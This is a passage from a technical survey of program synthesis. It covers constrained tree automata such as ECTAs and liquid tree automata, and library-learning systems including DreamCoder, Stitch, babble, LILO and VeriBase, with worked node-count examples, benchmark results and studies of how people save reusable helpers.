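They tested both techniques in Hectare, which takes the type of a desired Haskell function and combines library functions until it finds a suitable program. On 45 existing tasks with a library of 291 components, Hectare found the expected program in 43 cases within five minutes, compared with 39 for the earlier system Hoogle+. It was about seven times as fast on the tasks that both solved. Hectare solved 34 tasks with only static reduction, 36 with only dynamic reduction, and none without either. The researchers also chose 19 harder tasks from Stack Overflow to exercise a feature that Hoogle+ handled poorly. Hectare solved 13 of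 these, and an extended version of Hoogle+ solved 3.

Constraints also make some operations harder. Finding even one program in an ECTA is at least as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula can be true, which no known algorithm does quickly in every case. If constraints can appear inside cycles, no algorithm can always decide whether any program remains, so Koppel and colleagues forbid them there. Unlike an e-graph, their system also can't extract the best program according to a cost function.

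Equality constraints also do not help with the counter's split multiplication, because its two sides must differ. ECTAs leave out constraints that require a difference because their methods for reducing the options rely on finding what two sets have in common.

### Logical conditions between parts

Requiring two descriptions to be identical is often too strict. A function that needs a number of at least 0 should accept a number from 0 to 10, even though the conditions differ. *Liquid Tree Automata* (Mishra and Jagannathan, 2026) lets a constraint require that one condition logically imply another.

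Suppose *t*₁ and *t*₂ can each be "at least 0", "at least 5" or "exactly 7". An equality constraint accepts three of the nine pairs. The constraint that *t*₁ implies *t*₂ accepts six, including "exactly 7" for *t*₁ with "at least 5" for *t*₂, but rejects that pair in reverse. Liquid tree automata can also express equality, so they can represent anything that an ECTA can. They also allow "not", so a single multiplication could represent both `x*2` and `2*x` by requiring its sides to differ.

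Mishra and Jagannathan's system, Hegel, combines OCaml library functions. Each function comes with logical conditions on its input and output, such as a limit on the length of a list. Hegel solved all 42 tasks in the main test, in 7.6 seconds on average. Within the three-minute limit, the earlier system Synquid solved 20 and Hoogle+ solved 6. Hoogle+ was at a disadvantage because it converts the conditions into examples and uses them only to filter finished programs. Hectare was not included because it does not support such conditions, so the test does not directly compare the two kinds of constrained automaton.

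Hegel also solved eight larger tasks involving database applications, with solutions that averaged about 19 function calls. Each task took between 23 seconds and just over a minute.

Part of this speed comes from discarding alternatives. When one option has a more specific type than another, Hegel keeps only the more specific one. In one of the paper's examples, `x` is an integer of at least 0 and `y` can be any integer. Whatever accepts `y` also accepts `x`, so the method can drop `y`. Mishra and Jagannathan prove that Hegel will still find a suitable program if one exists within the size limit, but the program the user wanted may have contained `y`.

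### What a constraint does to an edit

A plain join lets a user replace one part without changing the others, but a constraint does not. If she changes the first *a* in *f*(*a*) + *f*(*a*) to *b*, the result is no longer in the set, so the system has to either reject the edit or change the second *a* as well.

The effects of an edit can also spread through several constraints. If the user in the typed example wants a number instead of a truth value, the only possible program changes from `isEven(n)` to `code(c)`, so both the function and its argument change. The representation is more exact than a plain join, which would have allowed `code(n)`, but her edit is less local.

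Sometimes the user wants the wider change. If a program uses the same threshold in two places, a constraint between them lets her change both with one edit, so she can't forget the second. The constraint makes it harder to change one threshold on its own, but she can delete it if she later wants them to differ. For *f*(*t*) + *f*(*t*), deleting it expands the set from three expressions to nine. In a plain automaton with three separate additions, she would have to rebuild that part of the structure to make the same change.

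These edits are safe only if the system keeps the automaton from before the reductions. Static reduction removed `not` because no truth value was available. If the user later adds a truth value to the components, `not` should be an option again, but the reduced automaton no longer contains it. Version spaces have the same problem when a user withdraws an example.

A user can also add two constraints that contradict each other, even though many expressions satisfy each one alone. Suppose one requires an expression to have the form *f*(*A*, *g*(*A*)), and another requires the form *f*(*g*(*B*), *B*). To satisfy both, *A* must be *g*(*B*) and *B* must be *g*(*A*), so *B* would have to be *g*(*g*(*B*)) and contain itself, which is impossible for a finite expression. Koppel and colleagues detect such contradictions with an e-graph. They add the paths from the constraints, merge those that must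 be equal, and check whether the result contains a cycle.

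## Learned libraries: finding reusable parts by compression

A constraint inside a program lets a user change two matching parts with one edit. A named function lets one edit change many programs, because each program calls the function instead of repeating its code. A library is the set of named functions that a learner may use in its programs. These functions are called abstractions, and they have parameters for the parts that vary. Engineers designed the functions in FlashFill's language by hand, whereas library learning finds functions automatically by searching existing programs for shared structure.

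### Counting the cost of a library

A repeated piece of code is worth turning into a function only if the function saves more than it costs. Library learners measure this by description length:

description length = size of the library + size of all programs rewritten with it

The best library minimizes the combined size of the library and the programs rewritten to use it. The library's size has to count, because otherwise a learner could store every program as a function and replace the program with a single call.

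A simple measure of size is the number of nodes in a program's syntax tree, where every operator, function name, variable and constant is a node. `2*(c+3)` has five nodes: `*`, `2`, `+`, `c` and `3`. Suppose a learner has four rules:

- `(a+1)+(a+1)`, with 7 nodes
- `(b+2)+(b+2)`, with 7 nodes
- `2*(c+3)`, with 5 nodes
- `2*(d+4)`, with 5 nodes

Together they have 24 nodes. All four double a sum, so the learner might add the function `double(e) = e+e`. Its body has three nodes, and a call such as `double(a+1)` has four.

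| Approach | Library | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rules alone | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Add `double`, matching only by form | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Add `double`, knowing that `e+e` equals `2*e` | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Rewrite every rule as `2*e`, with no library | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A learner that compares only the form of the code can use `double` in the first two rules. If it is also given the rule that `e+e` equals `2*e`, it can use `double` in all four. But that equality reduces the total to 20 nodes without any library, so it saves four of the five nodes and `double` saves only one.

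Cao, Kunkel and colleagues (2022), in *BABBLE*, count size in this way and show when a function is worth adding. If each gap appears once in the function's body, adding it changes the total by

*s* − *n* × (*s* − *g* − 1),

where *s* is the size of the body, *g* is the number of gaps and *n* is the number of uses. For a function with the body `2*e`, this is 3 − *n*, so the function starts to save nodes at the fourth use. For `x+y`, it is 3 however often the learner uses the function, so that function never pays for itself.

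Finding the best function is hard even in very simple cases. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, studied programs that are rows of symbols, where a function can only fix the symbols at certain positions. Fixing more positions saves more at each match but leaves fewer matches. They proved that choosing the best single function is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Real programs are trees, and their functions have gaps, so the search is even larger. The three best-known library learners differ mainly in how they make this search manageable.

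### DreamCoder: solving, compressing and dreaming

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, usually 100 to 200, each specified by a few examples or a picture. The system repeats three phases:

1. Solving, or "waking". DreamCoder takes a batch of tasks and searches for programs that solve them in its current language. A neural network looks at each task and estimates which functions its solution will need, so that the search tries the most promising programs first. The system keeps up to five programs per task.
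2. Compressing, or "abstraction sleep". It adds the function that most improves the description length of the library and the programs together, and continues until no addition helps.
3. Training on imagined tasks, or "dreaming". It assembles random programs from the library and runs them. The results become new tasks, whose solutions it already has. It trains the network on these and on the real tasks it has solved.

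DreamCoder measures size by probability. Let P(*L*) be the prior probability of a library *L*, which is lower for larger libraries, and let P(ρ | *L*) be the probability of a program ρ when its parts come from *L*. For tasks with exact examples, the compressing phase looks for the library that minimises

−log P(*L*) + Σ min(−log P(ρ | *L*)).

The sum is over the solved tasks, and the minimum is over the different ways of writing each task's solution. The first term is the description length of the library, and the second is that of the programs. Calling a common function adds less to the description length than calling a rare one.

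The phases support each other because the difficulty of the search is roughly the number of choices at each step raised to the power of the program's length. With 10 functions to choose from, six calls can form a million sequences. If new functions halve the length to three calls but double the choices to 20, only 8,000 sequences remain. A library shortens solutions but adds choices at each step, and the trained network compensates by ranking unlikely choices last.

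The compressing phase has to find structure that the programs share even when it isn't visible in their code. In one example, DreamCoder has solved two tasks on lists, doubling every number and subtracting one from every number. Each solution handles the first number, calls itself on the rest of the list, and stops when the list is empty, but one computes `first+first` and the other `first-1`. DreamCoder exposes the common part by running function calls backwards, replacing `first+first` with `f(first)`, where `f(z) = z+z`, and `first-1` with `f(first)`, where `f(z) = z-1`. The two programs are now identical except for the definition of `f`. Their shared part is `map`, a standard function that applies any `f` to every item in a list.

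There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite these programs by reversing calls. DreamCoder stores them in a graph that combines version space algebras with e-graphs. Each version space here contains equivalent ways of writing one program, whereas the counter's version space contained rival hypotheses. A graph of a million nodes represents all the rewritings and takes minutes to build, while listing them would take centuries. The graph grows exponentially with the number of calls reversed in a row, so DreamCoder limits that number to three.

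DreamCoder's best-known result is a program that sorts a list. After six cycles, DreamCoder had functions for filtering a list, finding the maximum and finding the *n*th largest number, each built from earlier ones. In less than 10 minutes, it used these to find a sorting program with five function calls. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it in that form by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. The estimate is only for that program, and a shorter sorting program may exist in the original language.

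The researchers tested DreamCoder in eight domains, including text editing, drawing, building towers and discovering physical laws. It solved more tasks, and faster, when it learned both the library and the network than when it learned only one. However, the cycle can only start if some tasks are easy enough to solve with the basic operations, and if the functions learned from those tasks are useful for the hard ones.

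### Stitch: building an abstraction from the top down

DreamCoder's compressing phase generates a huge number of rewritings and then looks for what they have in common. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, instead build the function directly and use the existing programs to decide which possibilities to pursue. Their tool, Stitch, works as follows:

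1. It starts with a single hole, written `??`, which matches every expression in the programs.
2. It fills a hole in every possible way. The filling may be an operator with new holes, a variable, a constant or one of the function's gaps.
3. It records where each resulting pattern matches. Filling a hole can only remove matches, so Stitch checks only the places where the previous pattern matched.
4. It calculates the most that any function built from the pattern could save, by assuming that every matching expression shrinks to nothing. If this limit is below the saving from the best function so far, Stitch discards the pattern and everything that could grow from it.
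5. When no remaining pattern can beat the best function, Stitch adds that function to the library, rewrites the programs with it and starts again.

In the four rules, `??+??` matches eight expressions, but `e+e` matches only two, because both sides must be the same. Using `e+e` saves three nodes in total. The pattern `c+??` matches only `c+3`, which has three nodes, so no function built from it can save more than three nodes.

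Stitch also discards patterns with unnecessary gaps. `X*Y` matches `2*(c+3)` and `2*(d+4)`, but `X` is `2` both times, so `2*Y` matches both with one fewer argument. Neither this rule nor the limit on savings makes Stitch miss the best function, apart from a rare exception that never changed the result in the researchers' preliminary experiments.

Bowers and colleagues ran Stitch on the programs that DreamCoder had found in five of its domains. Stitch found a function in tens of milliseconds, 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's compression, even though DreamCoder could use eight processors and Stitch only one. Stitch also used less than a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder's in four domains. In the fifth, list processing, DreamCoder sometimes did better because it can learn functions such as `map` that take another function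 as an argument.

A second experiment used eight sets of 250 longer programs that draw objects or build towers from blocks. DreamCoder found no functions in any of them, even with hours of running time and 256 GB of memory. Stitch learned up to ten functions from 80% of each set, taking an average of between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds, depending on the set. These functions made the remaining programs 2.6 to 11.6 times shorter. The largest reduction was for drawings of nuts and bolts, but it may overstate what Stitch would achieve on ordinary code. Cao and colleagues suspect that this set came from a program that already used functions such as "scaled polygon", which a library learner could then recover.

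Pruning was essential, because with all of its shortcuts turned off, Stitch found no function in any of the eight sets within 90 minutes and 50 GB of memory. With the shortcuts on, it found the best function within the first 10% of the search in seven of the eight sets, and spent the rest of the time confirming that no other function was better. A user can therefore stop the search early and usually still get the best function.

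The researchers also combined the two methods. They used DreamCoder's method to reverse one function call, stored the results in a version space and ran a variant of Stitch on it. The combination learned `map` and four similar functions in 51 minutes, while DreamCoder alone needed more than two and a half days.

Neither DreamCoder nor Stitch on its own uses facts about arithmetic. Both could find `double` in the four rules, but they would not recognise `2*(c+3)` as another use of it.

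### babble: comparing programs by what they mean

Babble, a tool by Cao and colleagues, takes a list of equalities as well as the programs. It finds functions by anti-unification, which computes the most specific pattern that matches two expressions. For `2+1` and `3+1`, the result is `X+1`. The pattern `X+Y` also matches both, but it is more general than necessary and takes an extra argument.

To anti-unify two expressions, babble compares them from the top down. Where both have the same operator or constant, babble copies it into the pattern, and where they differ, it inserts a variable. If the same pair of differing parts appears again, it reuses the same variable. For example, `2*(c+3)` and `2*(d+4)` share the multiplication, the `2` and the addition, but have `c` and `3` in one where the other has `d` and `4`, so the pattern is `2*(X+Y)`.

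This procedure finds nothing useful in `(a+1)+(a+1)` and `2*(c+3)`, whose top operators differ. So babble first puts the programs in an e-graph and then proceeds in four steps:

1. Equality saturation adds equal forms, such as `2*(a+1)` for `(a+1)+(a+1)`.
2. babble anti-unifies every pair of classes. It starts with the smallest expressions and reuses their results for the larger ones that contain them.
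3. It turns each pattern into a rewrite rule that replaces matching code with a function call, and adds the resulting calls to the e-graph.
4. It extracts the smallest version of all the programs together, counting the body of each function only once. Because there are too many combinations of functions to compare, it keeps only the most promising ones at each stage.

For the four rules, this finds the function `f(X,Y) = 2*(X+Y)`. Its body has five nodes and each of the four calls has three, for a total of 17. That is two fewer than with `double`, but `f` is less general because it only doubles sums.

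Keeping only the most specific patterns can also miss the best function. Without the equality, anti-unifying the first two rules gives `(X+Y)+(X+Y)`. A function with that body brings the total to 23, while the more general `double` brings it to 21. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can in theory lose the best pattern, but they found that it works well in practice.

The equalities also prevent harmless differences in the code from changing the library. In one of the paper's examples, three drawings made of regular polygons have 208 nodes, and a function for a scaled polygon reduces the total to 72. Some of the polygons include a useless instruction to scale the figure by 1. Deleting those instructions shortens the original programs to 196 nodes, but it leads a learner that compares only form to a worse library. That learner finds a function for an unscaled polygon and has to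 repeat the scaling outside it, which brings the total to 81. Given the equality that any figure equals itself scaled by 1, babble still reaches 72.

On DreamCoder's benchmarks, babble compressed programs better than DreamCoder did and ran orders of magnitude faster. Adding equalities for a domain improved the compression further. Babble also worked on the larger drawing programs that DreamCoder could not handle. Someone has to supply the equalities, and a false one would be as damaging as in any other e-graph.

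### Libraries for jazz, numerical code and chips

Three systems from 2026 apply these methods to problems where the programs, or the reasons for wanting a library, are different.

DreamCoder, Stitch and babble all compress programs that already exist. In *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony*, Ren, Guan and colleagues (2026) start from the chords of a piece of music and must also find the programs. In their language, a program explains a chord sequence as a tree of relations, such as one chord leading to another a fifth below. A sequence can have many such explanations. The researchers store all of them in one e-graph, then use babble's method to choose the explanations and the library together.

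They tested this on three pieces, *Red Clay*, *Valse Hot* and *Sunny*. Without a library, the explanations had 87 nodes. With a shared library, they had 27 and the library added 31, for a total of 58. With a separate library for each piece, the total was 75. The shared library included the chord sequence ii–V–I, a common jazz formula that the system had not seen labelled.

Compression also led to an unusual reading of *Red Clay*. Experts treat the first chord as the home chord, at the top of the piece's structure, but the system treats it as leading to the fifth chord because that lets it reuse a pattern from later in the opening. With only three pieces, one such reuse can outweigh everything else. Ren and colleagues expect that a larger collection would reduce the advantage of such readings, but their program is still too slow to run on the full corpus.

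Library learning can have goals other than short code. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) presents GrowLibm, a tool for finding mathematical functions that are worth an expert's time to implement. It uses Herbie, the program mentioned earlier that improves numerical code. Herbie tries thousands of equivalent forms of each calculation and discards most of them. GrowLibm collects these intermediate forms, cuts them into possible functions, merges equivalent ones, and ranks the rest by how much they would improve the calculations if they existed.

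One function GrowLibm found in PROJ, a map projection library, is log((1 + *x*) / (1 − *x*)). Calculating it step by step is inaccurate when *x* is close to 0. The function appears in several projections, sometimes with the top and bottom of the fraction swapped. GrowLibm recognises the swapped version as the same function applied to −*x*, whereas a search by form would treat it as different. GrowLibm does not recommend *e* sin φ, which appears in one of the same projections, because computers already calculate it accurately and a faster version would make little difference.

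After experts implemented the recommended functions, some calculations in the three scientific applications tested ran up to 2.2 times as fast with the same accuracy. The highest accuracy Herbie could reach on one PROJ calculation rose from 56.0% to 93.5%. These results depend on both the choice of functions and the experts' work.

*ReLay* (Chu, Cheng et al., 2026) applies library learning to analog chip layouts. Designers usually draw these by hand, so there were few programs to learn from. ReLay first translates a finished drawing into a program that reproduces it exactly. It uses an e-graph to find regular spacing and turns repeated parts into loops. A search based on Stitch then looks for functions that many layouts share. It accepts a function only if at least three programs from three independent design groups use it, which keeps one team's habits out of the library.

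The researchers collected 1,050 layouts and kept some out of the learning. In those held-out layouts, learned functions supplied 53–66% of the calls that build the layout. Programs were 70% longer without these functions. ReLay recovered 107 of 133 unfamiliar layouts exactly. Apart from three software defects, every failure involved something the library could not express, such as an unusual transistor.

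Chu and colleagues also had four AI agents design layouts for 43 circuits. Three of the agents, built on leading commercial models, spent 64–77% less per completed task with ReLay's library than when they wrote the geometry directly, and completed about as many tasks. The fourth, based on a much smaller open model, completed 58% of the tasks with the library, up from 5% without it. The library also contains functions written by people, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the learned functions.

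### A library changes what the learner prefers

Adding a function to a library edits the learner's vocabulary. The function need not let the learner express anything new, since the learner can always replace a call with the code behind it, but it makes some hypotheses shorter. In a 2020 version of the DreamCoder paper, Ellis, Wong and colleagues point out that programs that are shorter in the current language have higher prior probability.

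In the counter example, eight programs fit the first press, which turned 2 into 4, and each has three nodes. Suppose every extra node halves a program's starting weight, and the learner adds `double(A)`, where `A` is `x` or `2`. This gives two new programs, `double(x)` and `double(2)`, with two nodes each. Both turn 2 into 4, and each behaves like at least one of the original eight.

| Behaviour | Weight before | Weight after |
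|---|---|---|
| double | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| always 4 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| add two | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| square | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The "add two" hypothesis has lost a third of its weight, although nobody has pressed the switch again. A learner that keeps only its shortest programs would now drop it altogether. A later press could still refute doubling, but a learner with few observations relies heavily on its starting weights. Someone can therefore steer such a learner by adding or removing a function. The effect may not be the one they intended, since the "always 4" hypothesis gained more than doubling did.

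*Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (Krogmeier and Madhusudan, 2025) defines the synthesis of a domain-specific language (DSL) as the search for a language in which every task has a solution and the smallest programs that fit a task's training examples also pass its test examples. A library learner, by contrast, usually solves its tasks first and then compresses the solutions, so its library depends on which solutions it found.

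Suppose the counter's training example is 2 → 4 and its test example is 5 → 10. With `double` in the language, the smallest programs that fit the training example are `double(x)` and `double(2)`. Only `double(x)` passes the test, so this language is not good enough. A suitable language would allow only `x` inside `double`. Compression is meant to make good programs short, so it gives a learner no reason to add this restriction. DSL synthesis is also meant to make misleading programs, such as `double(2)`, long or impossible to write.

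Krogmeier and Madhusudan prove that, for a large class of languages, an algorithm can always find a suitable DSL or determine that none exists. They represent each possible DSL as a tree and construct a tree automaton that accepts the DSLs that solve all the tasks. They measure programs by the depth of their syntax trees instead of the number of nodes. They describe the problem as computationally very complex, and their results establish what is possible in principle.

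A good vocabulary for past tasks may be a poor one for future tasks. Hernandez Cano and colleagues studied how people deal with this. Sixty participants built patterns on a 10 × 10 grid by combining simple shapes, and could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" to reuse later. For half of them, each new pattern extended an earlier one, so compressing past solutions was a good strategy. The other half received patterns in groups of four that shared a hidden part, and past evidence alone often did not justify saving that part.

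In the second group, participants' most frequently saved helpers compressed the whole sequence, including the patterns still to come, better than helpers chosen by compressing past solutions. They were close to the best choice possible with hindsight, and they beat the helpers created by a language model. That model was GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, which the researchers chose as the weakest version that could complete the tasks. The comparison pools the participants' choices, so it does not show that a typical individual did as well. Hernandez Cano and colleagues suggest that library learners should predict which tasks will come next, but they have not yet built one that does.

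## Whether learned libraries are readable, reused and safe to change

A library learner keeps a function because it makes programs shorter. The function may still be hard to understand, later programs may never call it, and changing it may break the programs that already call it.

### Naming the functions

Compression tools such as Stitch number their functions instead of naming them. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adds names. A language model and an enumerative search write programs for tasks described in English, and Stitch finds functions that the solutions share. In a step called AutoDoc, a language model then uses each function's code and some examples of its use to write a name and a short description. For instance, AutoDoc renamed `fn_42`, which matches any of the letters a, e, i, o and u, to `vowel_regex`. Later names could build on this one, so a function that used `not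 vowel_regex` became `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

Grand and colleagues tested LILO on text editing, questions about scenes, and drawing. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs:

| System | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with numbered functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
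| Language model with named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and enumerative search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

The language model did worse at every kind of task when it was given a library whose functions had numbers instead of names. Adding names recovered part of the loss in text editing and most of it for scenes, but none in drawing. Even with names, the model did better without the library, by about 13 percentage points in text editing, 11 in drawing and less than one for scenes. The full system solved the most tasks, but its lead over the same search without a library was clear only in drawing, where its results varied widely between runs. The effect of names was tested only with the enumerative search turned off, so the table does not show how much they contribute to the full system.

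LILO's functions were useful even without their names. In a separate test, an enumerative search with no access to natural language solved 64% of the text-editing tasks using LILO's final library, 42% using DreamCoder's and 22% using the original programming language.

These experiments measured whether tasks were solved, not how well people understood the functions. The closest evidence on understanding comes from the study by Nazari and colleagues described earlier. Participants understood DreamCoder's unnamed sorting functions much better when they had an exact statement of what each part must do. A name is shorter than such a statement, but it isn't guaranteed to describe the function correctly.

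Some of AutoDoc's names and descriptions were vague or wrong. It named two polygon-drawing functions after their loops of moving and turning, so a reader would have to work out that the result is a polygon. It correctly described one function as changing an angle at each step, but then used similar wording for another, where it was unclear which angle this referred to. It described a third function as doubling a length that stays constant. Grand and colleagues suspect that such errors explain why names did not help with drawing.

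A wrong function name may be worse for a reader than a numbered one like `fn_42`, because someone who sees `fn_42` knows she has to look at the code. One safeguard is to turn the function's description into a test. If a function is described as doubling a length, running it on 3 should give 6. This catches false descriptions but not vague ones.

### Whether later programs use the library

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examines two systems whose libraries were reported to improve their scores in mathematics. In TroVE, a language model writes Python functions while solving word problems. LEGO-Prover collects lemmas, which are small proved statements, to use in proofs that the program Isabelle checks.

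LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only about 6% were inputs to a successful proof attempt, and exactly one appeared word for word in two proofs. When the researchers searched only for the lemmas' names, they found six that appeared in two proofs and none in three. TroVE ended up with 15 functions for 3,201 questions. Correct solutions reused two of these, tests for prime numbers and perfect squares, a total of three times.

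The researchers then disabled reuse. In a test on just 12 problems, a version of LEGO-Prover that could not share lemmas between problems solved only one fewer than the full version. TroVE normally makes 15 attempts at each question, some of which import functions from the library, and chooses the most common answer. When the researchers disabled importing but kept the same number of attempts, its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, including from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory.

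*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) traced TroVE's advantage over direct problem-solving to extra attempts rather than library reuse. In the original comparison, TroVE scored 20% and direct problem-solving scored 12%. When both methods had 15 attempts, direct problem-solving reached 24%. Correcting an error in how TroVE chose its final answer brought it to 25%, but the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

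LEGO-Prover's advantage also disappeared. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran it with newer models and compared it with a simpler method without a library. With GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29% and the simpler method 23% when both had the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt took about six times as much computation. With equal computation, the figures were 24% and 23%, and in all the other comparisons the simpler method did at least as well. The researchers also searched the proofs for edited copies of lemmas. The lemmas LEGO-Prover retrieved often resembled part of one proof, but they were no more likely than other lemmas to resemble part of a second.

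These results come from models that are now old, and from problems that may offer little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked through TroVE's questions and suspected that the questions were too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already contained most of what the questions had in common.

### Libraries that learners maintain

Three systems from 2026 provide better evidence for reuse. They merge, rank or reject what they learn instead of simply accumulating it.

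*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a library for writing programs together with proofs that they are correct. It starts from solved tasks and generalizes their code. For example, it turned a function that inserts a number into a list ordered by last digit into one that works for any ordering. It then adapts the theorems about that code and merges overlapping entries from different tasks. The proof checker Lean verifies the result. From 4,191 tasks, VeriBase produced 1,609 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems.

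With this library, three language models solved an average of 73% of tasks on three benchmarks, compared with 63% without it. A second library built from tasks similar to each benchmark's raised the average to 78.5%. Of 661 successful solutions from this last setting, at least 173 referred to a theorem from the libraries by its full name, and at least 117 referred to a piece of code. In one case, theorems about the largest number in a list, first needed to calculate how many people a waiting room must hold, helped to prove a program about overlapping intervals. The model ran out of time on that task without the library and finished in 213 seconds with it.

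Every attempt had the same 30-minute limit, but the total costs still differed because building the general library cost about $431. A library has to serve many later tasks to recoup that much.

On one benchmark, a model solved 69% of tasks without a library and 85% with VeriBase's. Without the merging step, the library was almost three times as large, but the model solved only 65% of tasks, fewer than with no library. When the model could search the original solutions instead, it solved 72%, so most of the benefit came from reorganising past work rather than from access to it.

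EvoLib, which Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026) present in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, stores both reusable procedures and written lessons about past mistakes. A language model combines similar entries, and the system gives each entry a weight that determines how often it appears in later prompts. Part of the weight measures how much the entry helps on later tasks:

log(average score with the entry) − log(average score without it).

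If attempts score 0.6 on average with an entry and 0.3 without it, this comes to log 2, or about 0.69. EvoLib lowers the weight of entries that stop helping but does not delete them. The scores come from the model's own checks, such as tests it writes, so they can be wrong.

With equal budgets of input and output tokens, EvoLib solved 77.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The best alternative, which made many independent attempts and chose one, solved 74.2%. EvoLib led by more on a set of planning tasks, 72.8% to 65.0%, and tied with the best alternative on one of two programming benchmarks. On the other programming benchmark, giving each problem its own library lowered the score, which suggests that EvoLib was transferring knowledge between problems.

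*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter form of selection in two kinds of simple grid game. A language model proposes actions and conditions for a planner to use. A component called the Curator keeps a proposal if the goals it makes newly achievable outweigh the storage it requires. The Curator kept `acquire_key_then_proceed` but rejected `pickup_object_at_position_4_2`, which worked but was useful in only one place.

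Dai and colleagues compared the Curator with WorldCoder, a system that writes its model of the world as code and adds to it in each new environment. The Curator's libraries were 2.3 times smaller in one kind of game and 1.6 times smaller in the other, and they worked better in both earlier and new environments. In the new environments, a version of the Curator that kept every reliable proposal succeeded in 3% and 6% of attempts, compared with 47% and 48% for the selective version. The researchers consider these results preliminary because they tested only two kinds of game.

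Selection can also reject something that a later task will need. One new environment required the player to place objects next to each other, and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. No training goal had involved a relation between two objects, so the Curator had no basis for keeping a condition such as "next to".

### What people choose to save

People can sometimes anticipate such needs. In the grid-pattern study described earlier, Hernandez Cano and colleagues found that people saved helpers that suited future patterns better than compression of past ones would predict. They measured compression by multiplying a helper's size by the number of solutions that contain it. Suppose four patterns share a hidden part of size 3, and the first complete pattern has size 5. After one pattern, the whole solution scores 5 and the hidden part scores 3. After all four, the hidden part scores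 12 and the first solution still scores 5. A learner that looks only at the past therefore saves the whole solution at first, while someone who expects more patterns of the same kind can save the hidden part immediately.

*Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (Zhao, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what appear to be the 30 participants whose patterns each extended an earlier one. These participants saved 470 helpers in total. They used helpers in 21% of the steps for the first pattern and 87% for the last. They also increasingly agreed on what to save. In several of the later puzzles, more than 80% of those who saved anything chose the same pattern, often the finished solution.

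The time people needed correlated with the number of programs a computer model with a similar library had to search (r = 0.82), but not reliably with the length of the shortest program the model found. So a library that allows short programs may still leave people with a hard search.

Dai and colleagues also found evidence that people do not simply prefer the smallest representation. They asked 70 people to work out how the properties of some flasks affected one another, using coarse, medium or fine measurements. Coarse measurements gave the simplest description, but their share of choices fell from 25% to 17% over the tasks, while that of medium ones rose from 35% to 46%. Medium measurements were detailed enough to reach the tasks' goals and less noisy than fine ones.

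For ordinary code, the evidence on whether compression matches human preference comes from a very small study. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents Librarian, which uses a language model to rewrite groups of Python programs around a shared library. It generates several versions and keeps the one with the lowest description length among those that pass the tests. As in DreamCoder, description length is based on probability, but here a language model supplies the probabilities. Familiar code is more probable, so this measure can favour a longer, conventional program over a short, cryptic one.

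Four people compared 19 pairs of rewritten programs without seeing their scores. Their preferences agreed best with description length, though the number of tokens (the small units of text a language model processes) was also a reasonable guide. All four were co-authors of the paper, and they had instructions to value functions that other programs could reuse. The pairs also included the versions with the highest and lowest scores, which may be easier to tell apart than typical ones. Librarian's functions had about five uses each on average, but 38% had only one, so a good overall score does not mean every function was worth having.

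### Changing a shared function

Suppose a learner has rewritten the four rules from the compression example as `double(a+1)`, `double(b+2)`, `double(c+3)` and `double(d+4)`. The table shows what they return for different versions of `double` when all four variables are 1:

| Body of `double(e)` | `double(a+1)` | `double(b+2)` | `double(c+3)` | `double(d+4)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `e+e` | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
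| `2*e` | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| `3*e` | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| `e*e` | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |

Changing the body of `double` to `3*e` corrects all four rules in one step if they all should have tripled their input, but it breaks the last two if only the first two should have. The edit also affects rules that use `double` indirectly. A function defined as `double(double(e))` would now multiply its input by nine instead of four.

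The learner grouped these rules because their code matched, but they may not always need to change together. If only the first two should change, a user can leave `double` as it is, add `triple(e) = 3*e`, and make those two rules call `triple` instead.

Versioning applies the same idea to every edit. The system keeps the old body, stores the new one as a separate version, and records which version each program calls. An edit then doesn't affect a program until someone switches that program to the new version, and they can switch it back. But a correction no longer reaches every program at once, and old versions accumulate. Old code also accumulates in WorldCoder. According to Dai and colleagues, part of its code tripled in size over four environments because deleting old branches would have broken earlier goals.

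Compression also works against keeping separate versions. By the node count used earlier, functions with the bodies `2*e` and `3*e` each add one more node than they save if they are used only twice. A learner that compressed its programs again would therefore put the code of both functions back into the rules. The rules would still give the right answers, but the next correction would mean editing each rule separately. LILO rebuilds its library from the original language in every round, so a function that a person has corrected could disappear unless she adds it to that language.

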